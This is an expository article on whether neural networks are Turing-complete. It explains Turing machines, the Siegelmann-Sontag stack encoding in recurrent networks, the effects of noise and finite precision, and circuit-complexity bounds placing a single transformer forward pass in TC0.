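# Whether neural networks can perform any computation, and what that says about the limits of trained systems

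## What general computation means, and what is disputed about neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function does something useful. Neural networks recognise images, translate text and, in the form of language models, write prose and computer programs. Since the early 1990s, researchers have proved that some kinds of network can run any algorithm, given enough memory and time. Other researchers have proved that some kinds of network cannot do certain fairly simple tasks. Both sets of results can be true because they rest on different assumptions about memory, time and numerical precision, but people have used them to make opposite forecasts about what artificial intelligence will be able to do. Understanding the argument requires some theory from the 1930s.

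### Turing machines

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to settle whether a mechanical method could decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. To do this, he needed an exact definition of calculating by rule. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936), he started from a person working with pencil on squared paper and reduced the activity to a tape of squares that are each blank or hold one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table specifies, for every combination of state and scanned symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

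Adding one to a binary number takes three rules. Salisbury University's *Turing Machine Examples* (2016), a course handout, has a version that starts with the head on the rightmost digit:

| Symbol under the head | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | move one square left and consult the table again |
| 0 | 1 | finish |
| blank | 1 | finish |

The handout adds six more rules, which only move the head back to the right-hand end. If the number is 1011, which is eleven, the head reads a 1, writes 0 and moves left, then does the same with the next 1. It then reads a 0, writes 1 and finishes, leaving 1100, which is twelve. If the number is 111, the head changes all three 1s to 0s and reaches a blank square, where the third rule writes a 1 to give 1000.

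The same three rules in the table work for a number with three digits or three million. Processing a longer number only takes more time and more tape. Most of the argument about neural networks concerns this property, that a finite set of rules covers inputs of every length.

Turing then noticed that a rule table can be written as text. He wrote each state as a D followed by some number of As and each symbol as a D followed by some number of Cs, and separated the rules with semicolons. That let him design "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". This universal machine starts with another machine's description on its tape. It looks up the rule that matches that machine's current state and symbol, writes out that machine's next complete situation (tape, head position, state), and repeats. Program and data share one tape, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's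 *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) accordingly describes the universal machine as a bare-bones model of almost every modern digital computer.

Computer scientists call a system universal, or Turing-complete, if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough memory and time. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, and some systems do it by accident. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue of such systems, includes the card game Magic: The Gathering, a single processor instruction that copies data from place to place, and PowerPoint animations, provided a user keeps clicking the only clickable object. A proof that a system is universal doesn't show that it is useful as a computer.

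### The Church-Turing thesis and its limits

The American logician Alonzo Church published a definition of calculability in the same year that looked very different, and Turing showed that the two definitions cover the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that they capture everything a mechanical method can do. A method is mechanical in this sense if it has finitely many exact instructions, it gives a result after finitely many steps, and a person could carry it out with paper and pencil, without insight. Nobody can prove the thesis, because it equates an informal idea with a formal one. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, nobody has found a counterexample, and other definitions built on quite different foundations have turned out to be equivalent.

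The thesis is about rote calculation. It does not imply that holding a conversation or running a company is rote calculation, so anyone who argues from universal computation to general intelligence has to add that premise.

Some well-defined problems have no mechanical solution. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, given any machine and its input, whether the machine will ever stop. Suppose a machine H could always decide this correctly. Then someone could build a machine D that takes the description of a machine, uses H to predict whether that machine halts when given its own description, and does the opposite, looping for ever if H predicts a halt and halting if H predicts a loop. Given its own description, D would halt exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Given the Church-Turing thesis, no computer of any design can solve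 the halting problem, which is why Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, writes of absolute limitations on computing agents. A neural network running on a computer is under the same limit, however large it is and however long it trains. This limit is agreed on, and the dispute is over tasks that ordinary computers can do.

Turing's definition also assumes unlimited tape and time, so it counts some functions as computable even though they would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. A laptop has finite memory, but people still call it a universal computer because it can run any program that fits and its owner can add storage. Much of the dispute about neural networks is over whether they should also be called universal despite having limited memory and time.

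### Neural networks, with and without a loop

In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, numbers pass through a series of layers from input to output. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every result, computing σ(Wx + b). A common choice of σ replaces negative numbers with zero. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) defines training as a search for weights that minimise a measure of error over a set of examples. In practice the search nearly always uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A feedforward network has a fixed number of inputs and layers, so it does the same amount of arithmetic for every input.

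A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers h, its state. At each step it combines the state with the next piece of input x to get a new state, roughly h′ = σ(Wh + Ux + b). The weights W and U are the same at every step, so the network can take in a sequence of any length. Like a Turing machine, it applies one fixed rule repeatedly, but its state also has to serve as the tape. In ordinary use, a recurrent network takes one step per input symbol and then stops. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that in the universality proofs, the network can keep taking steps for as long as the computation needs.

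Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, an operation called attention scores how relevant the other available positions in the text are to each position, then gives that position a mixture of their contents weighted by those scores. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To produce a sentence, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repetition gives a language model a loop that runs through the text it has written.

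Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, split a working system of this kind into a fixed function that maps N tokens to probabilities for the next token, a rule for picking that token, and a context manager. N is the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. The context manager is the surrounding program that selects which tokens to give the model when the text is longer than the window. Each model has a fixed window and a fixed precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number in the network.

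### Universal approximation is a different property

Neural networks had a reputation for universality before anyone proved that they could simulate Turing machines, because of a theorem about approximating continuous functions that George Cybenko published in 1989. In the form given in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), the theorem says that for any continuous function f on the unit cube (the set of all lists of d inputs, each between 0 and 1) and any tolerance ε greater than zero, there is a network F with a single hidden layer whose output F(x) differs from f(x) by at most ε at every point x of the cube. Wang (2025), in *A note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation Theorem*, found a mistake in Cybenko's proof that may be hard to repair with the same approach. The theorem still holds, because Funahashi, Hornik and Leshno each proved versions of it in other ways, and Leshno's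 version covers every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

The approximation theorem and universal computation differ in what is fixed first. In the approximation theorem, someone chooses the function, the bounded domain and the tolerance before getting a network, and a harder choice may require a bigger network. Universal computation requires a finite machine, fixed in advance, that can handle inputs of every length.

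A lookup table with 256 rows can add one to any eight-digit binary number without error. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that lookup tables are also universal in the approximation sense, because every function of d binary digits has a table that matches it. But the table contains no procedure for carrying, so adding one to nine-digit numbers takes a table with 512 rows. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) makes the same point with odd and even numbers. The universal approximation theorem guarantees a good network only within a chosen bounded region, whereas a network that works through the digits recursively can tell odd from even for numbers of any length.

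Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, object to the way people still cite the approximation theorem as if it showed that networks can learn anything. They say the theorem does not show that training will find the right weights, applies only to fixed functions on bounded domains, and presupposes a stable function to approximate, which they think human behaviour does not supply. Berzal, who is not an opponent of AI, agrees about training, and the restriction to bounded domains is part of the theorem. The objection about stable functions is much more contentious, and it concerns people and their surroundings more than networks. Landgrebe and Smith believe that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, yet they accept that networks have the capacity to represent what they would need to. They argue that nobody can get an adequate model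 of a complex system, not that the system would be uncomputable if somebody had one. This argument is separate from any bound on a network's computing power.

### The inference and its mirror image

The optimistic inference is that neural networks of a certain kind can do any task a computer can, because they are universal, and a universal machine can do whatever a computer can do.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) prove that a publicly available language model, Llama 4, can simulate a universal machine if it keeps reading and extending its own output. They prove something similar for untrained networks with random weights. Other researchers had reported that language models cannot plan, reason logically or correct their own errors. Lewandowski and colleagues reply that such failures "cannot properly be attributed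 to inherent computational limitations". They attribute the failures to prompts that did not elicit the right computation.

The opposite argument starts from the limits of actual networks. Any actual network has a fixed number of layers, a fixed precision and a finite context window, so the work it does in each forward pass and the information it can hold are both bounded. Some tasks exceed those bounds once the inputs are long enough. On this view, the network can never do those tasks, and further training is a waste of money. This implies a capability ceiling, a level of performance that a kind of system cannot exceed however much its builders scale or train it.

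Each of these arguments moves from a theorem about what a class of machines could compute to a prediction about what a trained system will do, and a lot can go wrong in between. Consider a network that is supposed to add one to binary numbers. Does any setting of its weights carry correctly at every length? That is a question of expressivity, and training has no bearing on it. (The random networks of Lewandowski and colleagues are as universal as Llama 4, and presumably nobody would pay to talk to one.)

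Even if a suitable setting exists, it may require far more resources than is practical. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof that recurrent networks are universal encodes the entire tape in one number, which needs more bits as the tape fills up. For approximation, Berzal describes a bound by Andrew Barron showing that a network with H hidden units can approximate a certain class of well-behaved functions with error at most C/√H. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many units.

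Training must then find the setting with a feasible amount of data and computing, which is the question of learnability. A network trained only on eight-digit numbers might learn a rule for carrying or something closer to the 256-row table, and either would give it a perfect score on eight-digit numbers. Even a network that has learned the right rule may make occasional errors. If it gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a thousand-step calculation without error only about 37 percent of the time. The theorems don't cover reliability, because a Turing machine by definition makes no errors.

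Researchers in this dispute differ mainly over which of these matters most, and they take roughly four positions, some of which are compatible. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans hold that networks are universal computers and that the remaining difficulty is programming them. Complexity theorists such as William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have argued that real networks are bounded machines. Under certain assumptions about precision, they place a single forward pass within TC0, a class of shallow circuits.

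Cui and colleagues argue that what a network can compute is determined by the memory and tools around it. The same transformer can be weak under one context manager and universal under another. If the manager can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete regardless of what the transformer contributes.

The remaining position is that what training finds matters more than what a network could represent. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* argues that a person can write the weights for the recurrent constructions by hand, but gradient descent seems unlikely to find weights that exploit unlimited precision. *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (2021) makes learnability part of the definition of approximation, so a network counts as approximating a Turing machine only if the approximation can also be learned from data.

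## The case for universality: recurrent networks that simulate any Turing machine

### Nets of on-off neurons

The question of what a network of neurons can compute goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), which treated a neuron as a device that either fires or stays silent at each tick of a clock. The neuron fires if the number of its excitatory inputs that fired at the previous tick reaches a threshold and none of its inhibitory inputs fired. Such neurons can act as logic gates. For example, a neuron with two excitatory inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, and "or" if its threshold is one.

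McCulloch and Pitts also considered nets with loops, in which activity can circulate indefinitely. They remarked that a net with a tape, a scanner and some way of acting on the tape could compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can, while a net with loops but no tape could compute only some of them. They said this was easy to show but did not give a proof.

The American logician Stephen Kleene found McCulloch and Pitts's treatment of loops obscure and reworked the theory for the RAND Corporation in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951). He explained that a net of N on-off neurons has only 2^N possible firing patterns, and that its next pattern depends only on the present one and the input. That makes it a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Kleene proved that finite automata can detect exactly the patterns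 that can be built from fixed-length pieces by alternatives, succession and repetition. Computer scientists now call these the regular languages.

His example of a pattern outside this class is a signal that fires only at times 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Suppose a net with r states could check for this pattern, and the signal follows it up to some large square s² and then goes silent for ever. The next firing is due at (s + 1)², so for the 2s ticks in between, the silence is correct and the net should be in a state that means "right so far". If 2s is greater than r, the net must revisit a state during those ticks. Because its input no longer changes, it then cycles for ever through states that all mean "right so far" and never detects the missing firing. A net with more states fails in the same way when s is larger.

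Kleene noted that a Turing machine is not a finite automaton, because the amount of tape it can use has no bound fixed in advance. He suggested thinking of it as a finite automaton that can store information in its surroundings and retrieve it later. For the next four decades, anyone who wanted a universal network had to give it external storage, an unlimited supply of neurons, or a more powerful kind of neuron.

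### Keeping the tape in two numbers

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, then at Rutgers University, chose the more powerful neuron. In 1987, Jordan Pollack had described a universal network with a finite number of neurons, but it multiplied neuron values together, and he conjectured that this was necessary. *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) showed that the multiplication was unnecessary. Its network used fewer than 100,000 neurons, but the way it stored symbols made the simulation exponentially slow. The version that people usually cite is much faster and smaller, and was published as a conference paper, *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992), and in a journal in 1995.

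In their networks, a neuron's value can be any fraction from 0 to 1. The neurons update by the usual recurrent rule, with a nonlinear function s that clips its input, so s(x) is 0 if x is below 0, 1 if x is above 1, and x otherwise. All the weights are rational numbers (ordinary fractions).

The proof first replaces the tape with two stacks. A stack is a store in which only the top item is accessible. A machine can push a new item on top or pop the top item off. The proof cuts the tape at the head and puts the left part in one stack and the right part in the other, with the symbols nearest the head on top. Moving the head one square then means popping a symbol from one stack and pushing it onto the other.

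Each stack goes into a single neuron. If the stack holds the bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, counting from the top, the neuron's value is

q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + (2b₃ + 1)/4³ + …

A stored 0 therefore contributes a 1 in base four and a stored 1 contributes a 3. An empty stack has the value 0. The stack 1, 0, 1 has the value 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, which is 55/64. The network can do everything it needs to with this number by multiplying by constants, adding and clipping:

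| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | s(4q − 2) | s(23/16) = 1 |
| Check that the stack is not empty | s(4q) | s(55/16) = 1 |
| Pop | 4q − 2(top) − 1 | 7/16, the stack 0, 1 |
| Push 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 119/256, the stack 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Push 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | 247/256, the stack 1, 1, 0, 1 |

Pushing the popped bit back restores the original number, since 7/16 divided by four is 7/64, and adding 3/4 gives 55/64.

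The bits are stored in base four, with the digits 1 and 3 standing for 0 and 1, because ordinary binary does not work. In binary, a stack with 1 on top and zeros below has the value 1/2, and a stack with 0 on top and a long run of ones below has a value just under 1/2. A neuron's output changes continuously with its input, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 between two almost equal numbers. Binary also gives an empty stack and a stack full of zeros the same value. In the base-four encoding, every stack with 0 on top has a value from 1/4 up to 1/2, and every stack with 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4, so the clipped function can rise from exactly 0 to exactly 1 in the gap between them.

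The remaining difficulty was to choose among the operations without multiplying by a control signal, which is what Pollack's network did. Siegelmann and Sontag used large negative terms as off switches. Suppose a signal c is 1 when the network should pop the stack and 0 when it should leave the stack alone. The update is

s( s(4q − 2(top) + 3c − 4) + s(q − c) ).

For q = 55/64 and c = 1, the first inner term is 7/16 and the second clips to 0, which pops the stack. If c = 0, the first term is negative and clips to 0, and the second is 55/64, so the stack doesn't change.

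The rule table is the easiest part to implement. Each state of the machine has its own neuron, and the expression s(a + b + c − 2) is 1 only if the bits a, b and c are all 1. A neuron can therefore detect a combination such as "state five, with a 1 on top of the left stack", and other neurons use its output to select the next state and the stack operations. Siegelmann and Sontag arranged these operations in four layers, so the network takes four steps for each step of the machine. A network built this way from the rules for adding one to a binary number would carry correctly for numbers of any length, using the same weights.

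They designed a universal network with 1,058 neurons, based on a small universal machine of Marvin Minsky's, and thought a more careful design could be much smaller. The network's weights never change. According to Kilian (1993), a single choice of weights is enough, and the network's initial state determines which machine it simulates. The network isn't trained, but comes with a built-in program for running other programs.

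The ability to simulate any Turing machine also makes some questions about these networks undecidable. Siegelmann and Sontag pointed out that no algorithm can decide, for every network of this kind, whether a given neuron will ever take the value 0, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. The question is decidable for networks of on-off neurons, because they have only finitely many states.

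### What the construction costs

The value 55/64 is 0.110111 in binary, which uses six digits to store three symbols. Each symbol added to a stack takes two more bits of precision, so a 16-bit number can hold eight symbols. For the 32-bit floating-point numbers common in computing, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, put the limit at roughly fifteen pushes of a zero. A stack holding a megabyte of data would need a number with about 16 million binary digits.

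The proof needs unbounded precision, meaning that no limit is fixed in advance on how many digits a neuron's value may have. This is a weaker requirement than infinite precision, which people often say the proof needs. A machine that has run for finitely many steps has used finitely many squares, so each neuron's value has finitely many digits at any moment. A Turing machine's tape is unbounded in the same sense. But a computer that stores each neuron in a fixed number of bits can't store the extra digits when the stack gets deep.

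Siegelmann and Sontag describe their simulation's running time as linear, meaning that the number of network steps is proportional to the number of machine steps. But this counts every step equally, regardless of how many digits it involves, and an actual computer takes much longer to do arithmetic on a 16-million-digit number than on a 16-digit one. The network must also be allowed to keep running after its input ends, which recurrent networks in ordinary use do not do.

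Even with unlimited precision, a network that must stop when its input stops cannot perform universal computation. Weiss and colleagues observe that such a machine can use only as much tape as is proportional to the length of its input. Removing unlimited precision as well restricts the network much further. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, treats networks of on-off neurons that have fixed precision and do a fixed amount of work per symbol. These networks recognise only regular languages, the lowest level of the standard hierarchy. Relaxing both restrictions lets recurrent networks reach the highest level, the languages that Turing machines can recognise.

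### Weights with infinitely many digits

Siegelmann and Sontag also claimed that a network whose weights can be any real numbers, including ones whose digits follow no rule, can compute functions that no Turing machine can. *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's later research group at UMass Amherst, gives the halting problem as an example.

The stack encoding makes it fairly easy to see how this could be true. Suppose we number all programs, each paired with an input. Let h₁ be 1 if the first program eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't, let h₂ be the same for the second, and so on. We can treat these infinitely many bits as a stack and encode them as a single number w between 0 and 1. This number is well defined, though no algorithm can produce its digits. If w is a weight in a network, the network can determine whether the 500th program halts by copying w into a neuron, popping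 the stack 499 times and reading the top bit.

The same trick works for any yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, but it can be extremely slow. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, so the answer for a particular string may be that far down the stack. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog computation via neural networks*, found that networks with real weights can answer any such question if they can take exponential time. In polynomial time, which means a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length, they can solve exactly the problems in the class P/poly, which still makes them more powerful than Turing machines. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time if it gets a hint of moderate size for each input length, and in the networks the digits of the weights supply the hints.

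The obvious objection is that the network in the example doesn't work out which programs halt. The answers are in its weight from the start, and no procedure can put them there. An ordinary Turing machine could do the same with that infinite list already on its tape. Siegelmann's own research with José Balcázar and Ricard Gavaldà fits this objection. They measured how much information the weights contain and found a hierarchy of networks between those with rational weights and those with arbitrary real weights, with more power where the weights contain more information. Siegelmann also showed that a network with rational weights can compute more than a Turing machine if it can flip a coin whose probability of heads is a suitable real number, which supplies the extra information.

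The claim about real-number weights is mathematically correct, but it does not support any forecast about trained language models, because their weights are finite strings of bits produced by a computer. If nature contains quantities with infinitely many digits, a physical network might get such weights without anyone putting them there, but nothing suggests that the digits would answer a question anyone wanted to ask.

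### Noise

The construction with rational weights is also very sensitive to error. Each pop multiplies the neuron's value, along with any error in it, by four. An error of one part in a million therefore grows to about one after ten pops, making the contents of the stack meaningless. Two stacks that differ only in their tenth symbol have values about two millionths apart, so a larger disturbance can hide the difference.

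Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that no cleverer encoding can get around this. In their model, random noise shifts the whole state of the network a little after every step, and the network must give the right answer with a probability that is above one half by some fixed margin. Under a mild assumption about the smoothness of the noise, which Gaussian noise satisfies, such a network can recognise only regular languages. This holds however small the noise is, however long the network runs, and even if its weights are arbitrary real numbers. Any amount of this noise therefore reduces a network that could match or exceed a Turing machine to the power of one of Kleene's finite automata.

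They also proved, as a partial converse, that a recurrent network can recognise any regular language perfectly if the noise stays below a bound that depends on the language. Finite automata therefore describe fairly well what these noisy networks can do in general, and less noise allows automata with more states.

The theorem applies most directly to analogue hardware and to brains. A digital computer avoids random drift by rounding each value to a fixed set of possibilities, but this rounding also limits a network with a fixed number of neurons to finitely many states. A thousand neurons with 16 bits each have 2^16,000 joint states, so we can infer very little about how the network will perform on inputs of ordinary length from the fact that it is a finite automaton. A laptop with fixed memory is a finite automaton too. How efficiently a network uses its bits matters more in practice, and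 recurrent networks differ a lot in this.

### Why some recurrent networks can count

Weiss and colleagues studied recurrent networks as people use them in practice, with fixed precision and one step per input symbol. Their main test was counting. A finite automaton cannot recognise exactly the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because it would need a separate state for each possible number of a's. A machine with one counter can do it by adding one for every a, subtracting one for every b, and checking for zero at the end.

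The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent design from 1997 that was widely used for language before transformers. It keeps a list of memory cells and updates each one by the rule

c′ = f·c + i·g

where the network calculates f, i and g afresh at each step. The values f and i, called gates, lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1 and g is 1, the cell goes up by one. If g is −1, it goes down by one. With f at 1 and i at 0, it keeps its value. Nothing in the rule confines c to a fixed range, so it can serve as a counter.

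The simple recurrent network has no such place to keep a count. It passes its whole state through a squashing function, usually the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. To count higher, the network has to use smaller and smaller differences within that range, and at fixed precision these eventually become too small to represent. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which many people had considered more or less interchangeable with the LSTM, has the same problem. Its new state is a weighted average of its old state and a number between −1 and 1, so it can never leave that range. A simple network can count if it replaces the squashing function with one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, but such networks are notoriously hard to train.

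LSTMs also have a practical advantage in counting because they use gates at the ends of their range, where they are easy to keep steady. A GRU would have to hold its gates at exact intermediate values. In training experiments by Weiss and colleagues, an LSTM trained on up to 100 a's counted reliably to 256, whereas a GRU started making errors at 39.

An LSTM with fixed precision can't count forever either. A standard 32-bit floating-point number represents every whole number up to about 16.8 million, after which adding one may have no effect. That limit is still far higher than fifteen, because counting to n takes a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of n, while storing n symbols in Siegelmann and Sontag's stack takes 2n bits.

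Counters are a poor substitute for a tape, though. Two are enough for universal computation if there is no limit on running time, but the counts then have to encode the tape's contents, so they need at least as many bits as the tape does. A counter machine that takes one step per symbol cannot recognise palindromes (strings that read the same in both directions), because it would have to remember the order of the symbols as well as how many there were. An LSTM in ordinary use can therefore do some things that no finite automaton can, up to a generous limit, but it is much less powerful than a Turing machine.

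### Adding neurons as the tape grows

Siegelmann returned to the problem almost thirty years after the original proof. In *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), she and Chung fixed the precision of every neuron and let the number of neurons grow.

They started by improving the old construction. With unbounded precision, their network takes three steps for each step of the machine. For a machine with Q states and G symbols, it needs 2G + QG + 5 neurons, plus one for each bit needed to label the states. A known universal machine has six states and four symbols, so its network needs 8 + 24 + 5 + 3, or 40 neurons, compared with 1,058 in the old construction. However, a machine this small can be slow. It may need a number of steps proportional to T⁶ to reproduce T steps of another machine, so a thousand-step computation could take roughly a billion billion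 steps.

They then removed the need for unbounded precision. Suppose each neuron can hold at most p symbols. The network keeps only the symbols closest to the tape head, between one and p on each side. When one side fills up, the network packs the symbols farther from the head into a neuron and pushes it onto a stack of neurons, which the paper calls a growing memory module. When a side runs out, the network pops a neuron and recovers its symbols. It controls each module through two of its own neurons, one for pushing and one for popping. If a 16-bit neuron holds eight binary symbols, a tape of a thousand symbols takes about 125 neurons. Stored neurons don't change until the network pops them, so the time for each step does not depend on how many there are.

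A network of 54 neurons with two modules, one for each side of the tape, can simulate a universal Turing machine. The theorem about noise does not rule this out, because it covers networks with a fixed number of components, and the total number of neurons here has no limit.

The 2021 version answers the complaint about precision well. Instead of the absurd requirement that a single neuron hold millions of digits, it requires adding memory when the memory runs out, which every computer user accepts. But it loses part of what made the 1992 result striking, because Siegelmann and Sontag's network consisted only of a fixed set of neurons. In the 2021 version, the 54 neurons are the control unit, the modules are the tape, and the rules for pushing and popping are outside the ordinary update equation. McCulloch and Pitts described a similar arrangement in 1943.

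A fixed number of neurons whose values have fixed precision can be in only finitely many joint states, so a network built from them must store an unlimited tape somewhere else. In *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism of the Neural State Turing Machine*, Mali, Kifer and Ororbia (2023) report that a network of 13 neurons can simulate any Turing machine in real time, using finite-precision connections that multiply several signals together. If the values of those neurons also had fixed precision, this network would need to store the tape elsewhere too.

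Chung and Siegelmann's proof extends to networks that other researchers had designed for training. Several of these attach a stack to a recurrent network, and the stack can serve as a growing memory module with only a constant-factor slowdown. But neural Turing machines, despite their name, have a memory bank of fixed size, so with fixed precision they can simulate only Turing machines that stay within a fixed amount of tape.

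## The case for limits: what one pass through a transformer cannot compute

### The same number of steps for every question

In the universality proofs for recurrent networks, the network can keep running until the computation ends. A transformer's forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so an 80-layer model applies 80 layers to every input, whether the problem is a simple sum or the outcome of a thousand-move game. A longer input gets more arithmetic, because each layer runs at every position and compares positions with one another. But within a layer, no position needs another's output from that layer, so a computer can process them all at once. If we count adding up a list of numbers as one operation, the longest chain of operations that must happen in sequence is the same length for every input.

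Designers wanted transformers to be easy to run in parallel because that makes training on huge amounts of text practical. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits on what it can compute.

A fixed number of steps rules out fewer problems than one might expect, though. The Turing machine for adding one to a binary number carries one digit at a time, so a million 1s in a row take it a million steps. But a digit changes exactly when every digit to its right is a 1, so a shortcut is to check this for all the digits at the same time. We therefore can't conclude that a problem needs many steps just because the usual method is sequential, and we need to know which problems have no such shortcut.

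### Boolean circuits and TC0

Computer scientists study this question with Boolean circuits, which consist of gates joined by wires that never form a loop. Each gate takes some bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the circuit takes if every gate acts as soon as its inputs are ready. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a method for all lengths corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each length n.

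The class AC0 contains the problems that such families can solve with a depth that stays the same for every n and a size that grows at most polynomially. An AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. Adding one to a binary number is in AC0. For each digit, an AND gate takes in all the digits to its right, and a few more gates flip the digit if the AND gate outputs 1. The class TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. AC0 circuits provably can't take a majority vote, so TC0 is strictly larger. TC0 circuits can also multiply long numbers.

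A single procedure must also generate the circuits for all input lengths. Otherwise the circuit for length n could output a stored bit recording whether the nth computer program halts, which is the same trick as hiding the answers in a real-number weight. The usual requirement, called uniformity, is that a Turing machine can print the circuit for any n using memory proportional to log n.

TC0 is near the bottom of a ladder of classes, each of which contains the one before:

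| Class | Resources | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth; AND, OR and NOT gates | Adding one to a binary number |
| TC0 | The same, with majority gates | Taking a majority vote |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n, gates with at most two inputs | Composing permutations of five objects |
| L | Ordinary computer, memory proportional to log n | Finding out whether two points in a network are connected |
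| P | Ordinary computer, polynomial time | Checking whether a set of if-then rules leads to a contradiction |

### Turning a transformer into a circuit

Early proofs covered only simplified attention. If each position can look up only the single highest-scoring position, a forward pass stays within AC0. Merrill, Sabharwal and Noah Smith then let a position average over several positions tied for the highest score, which raised the bound to TC0. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* replaced the restriction on attention with one on precision.

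Suppose the input has n tokens, and the numbers the model holds at each position take up at most c·log₂ n bits in total, for some constant c. If n is 1,024 and c is 2, that is 20 bits. Any function of 20 bits has a lookup table with 2²⁰ rows, which is about a million, or n². In general, the table has n^c rows, which is polynomial in n. A circuit of depth three can implement the table, using NOT gates, then one AND gate for each row, then one OR gate for each bit of the answer. A circuit of depth three can therefore compute any part of the transformer that takes input from only one or two positions.

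Attention also has to combine information from all n positions. The circuit first calculates a score for every pair of positions, which takes depth three. It adds up n scores so that it can turn them into shares, and this takes some constant depth D. It multiplies each position's contents by its share, with depth three, and adds up n results, with depth D again. A last circuit of depth three does the work of the feedforward part of the layer. Each layer thus takes depth 9 + 2D, and a model with d layers takes

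3 + (9 + 2D)d,

where the extra 3 is for turning tokens into numbers. The formula does not contain n, so the whole forward pass is in TC0. The additions are the steps that need majority gates, which is why attention to a single position stays in AC0.

The proof makes several assumptions, and most of them suit actual language models fairly well:

| Assumption | Actual language models |
|---|---|
| The number of layers stays the same as inputs get longer | True |
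| Each position holds a number of bits proportional to log n | They hold a fixed number of bits |
| Calculating the embeddings, attention scores and feedforward functions takes little memory | True of ordinary arithmetic at this precision |
| The model rounds sums over many positions | True |
| One network handles inputs of every length | True only up to the context window |
| The model does not read its own output | False when it generates text |

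What a single pass can compute depends heavily on the assumed numerical precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of these results, explains that fixed precision reduces a single pass to AC0, so it could not even take a majority vote over arbitrarily many tokens. Allowing arbitrary real numbers can make it much more powerful. Logarithmic precision is a reasonable compromise because it gives each position just enough bits to store the address of another. For a window of a million tokens, that is only about 20 bits, and models typically store thousands of 16-bit numbers at each position. Fixed precision is therefore no more restrictive than logarithmic precision at the lengths that models actually handle.

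TC0 also does not greatly overstate what transformers can do. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0 if the list of numbers at each position may grow polynomially with n. Merrill and Sabharwal also designed a transformer that takes an input and a description of a threshold circuit, and computes the circuit's output on that input in one pass. It resembles Turing's universal machine, but it can run only circuits up to a depth fixed in advance.

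### What depends on an unproved separation

The proof excludes a task only when combined with a proof that the task is outside TC0, and such proofs are rare. One concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for every possible choice. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is outside a version of TC0 with a stricter uniformity requirement, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) places transformers within that version. One pass therefore cannot compute the permanent exactly for tables of every size. But nobody knows an efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer either, so the result does not show a weakness specific to transformers.

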